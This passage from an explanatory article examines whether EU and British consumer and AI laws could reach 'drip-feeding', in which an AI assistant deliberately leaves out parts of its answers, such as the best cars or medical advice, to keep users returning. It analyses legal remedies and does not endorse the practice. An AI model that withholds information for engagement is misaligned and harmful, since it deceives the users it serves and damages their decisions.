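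The European Union's AI Act bans purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions, but only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. Stretching haircut advice over a few extra exchanges wouldn't meet that standard, though withholding medical advice might.

The EU's older directive on unfair commercial practices has no such threshold. It forbids traders to hide important information if this leads an average consumer to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. The European Commission's 2021 guidance counts continuing to use a service as such a decision, so drip-feeding could break this law if a regulator could prove it was deliberate. The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to deal more directly with manipulative interfaces, addictive design and subscription traps. The Commission's 2026 work programme scheduled a proposal for the last quarter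 of the year, after which the European Parliament and national governments would have to agree on a text. The act would cover drip-feeding only if "addictive design" included the content of an answer as well as features such as endless scrolling.

Britain's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 requires subscription sellers to send regular reminders, offer cooling-off periods and make it easy to cancel. The government postponed these rules from spring 2026 to autumn 2026 at the earliest. Reminders should help people who pay for an assistant they no longer use, but they do nothing about incomplete answers.

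Other British rules come closer to covering drip-feeding. Companies that sell services to consumers must use reasonable care and skill in providing them, and a court might find that an assistant that deliberately left out the best cars fell short of that standard. The buyer would first have to discover the omission, and few people would sue over it. The Competition and Markets Authority is better placed to act. Since April 2025 it has been able to fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide turnover for unfair practices, including misleading omissions, without going to court. It can also demand internal documents, which might show whether a provider had kept the instalments because they brought users back.
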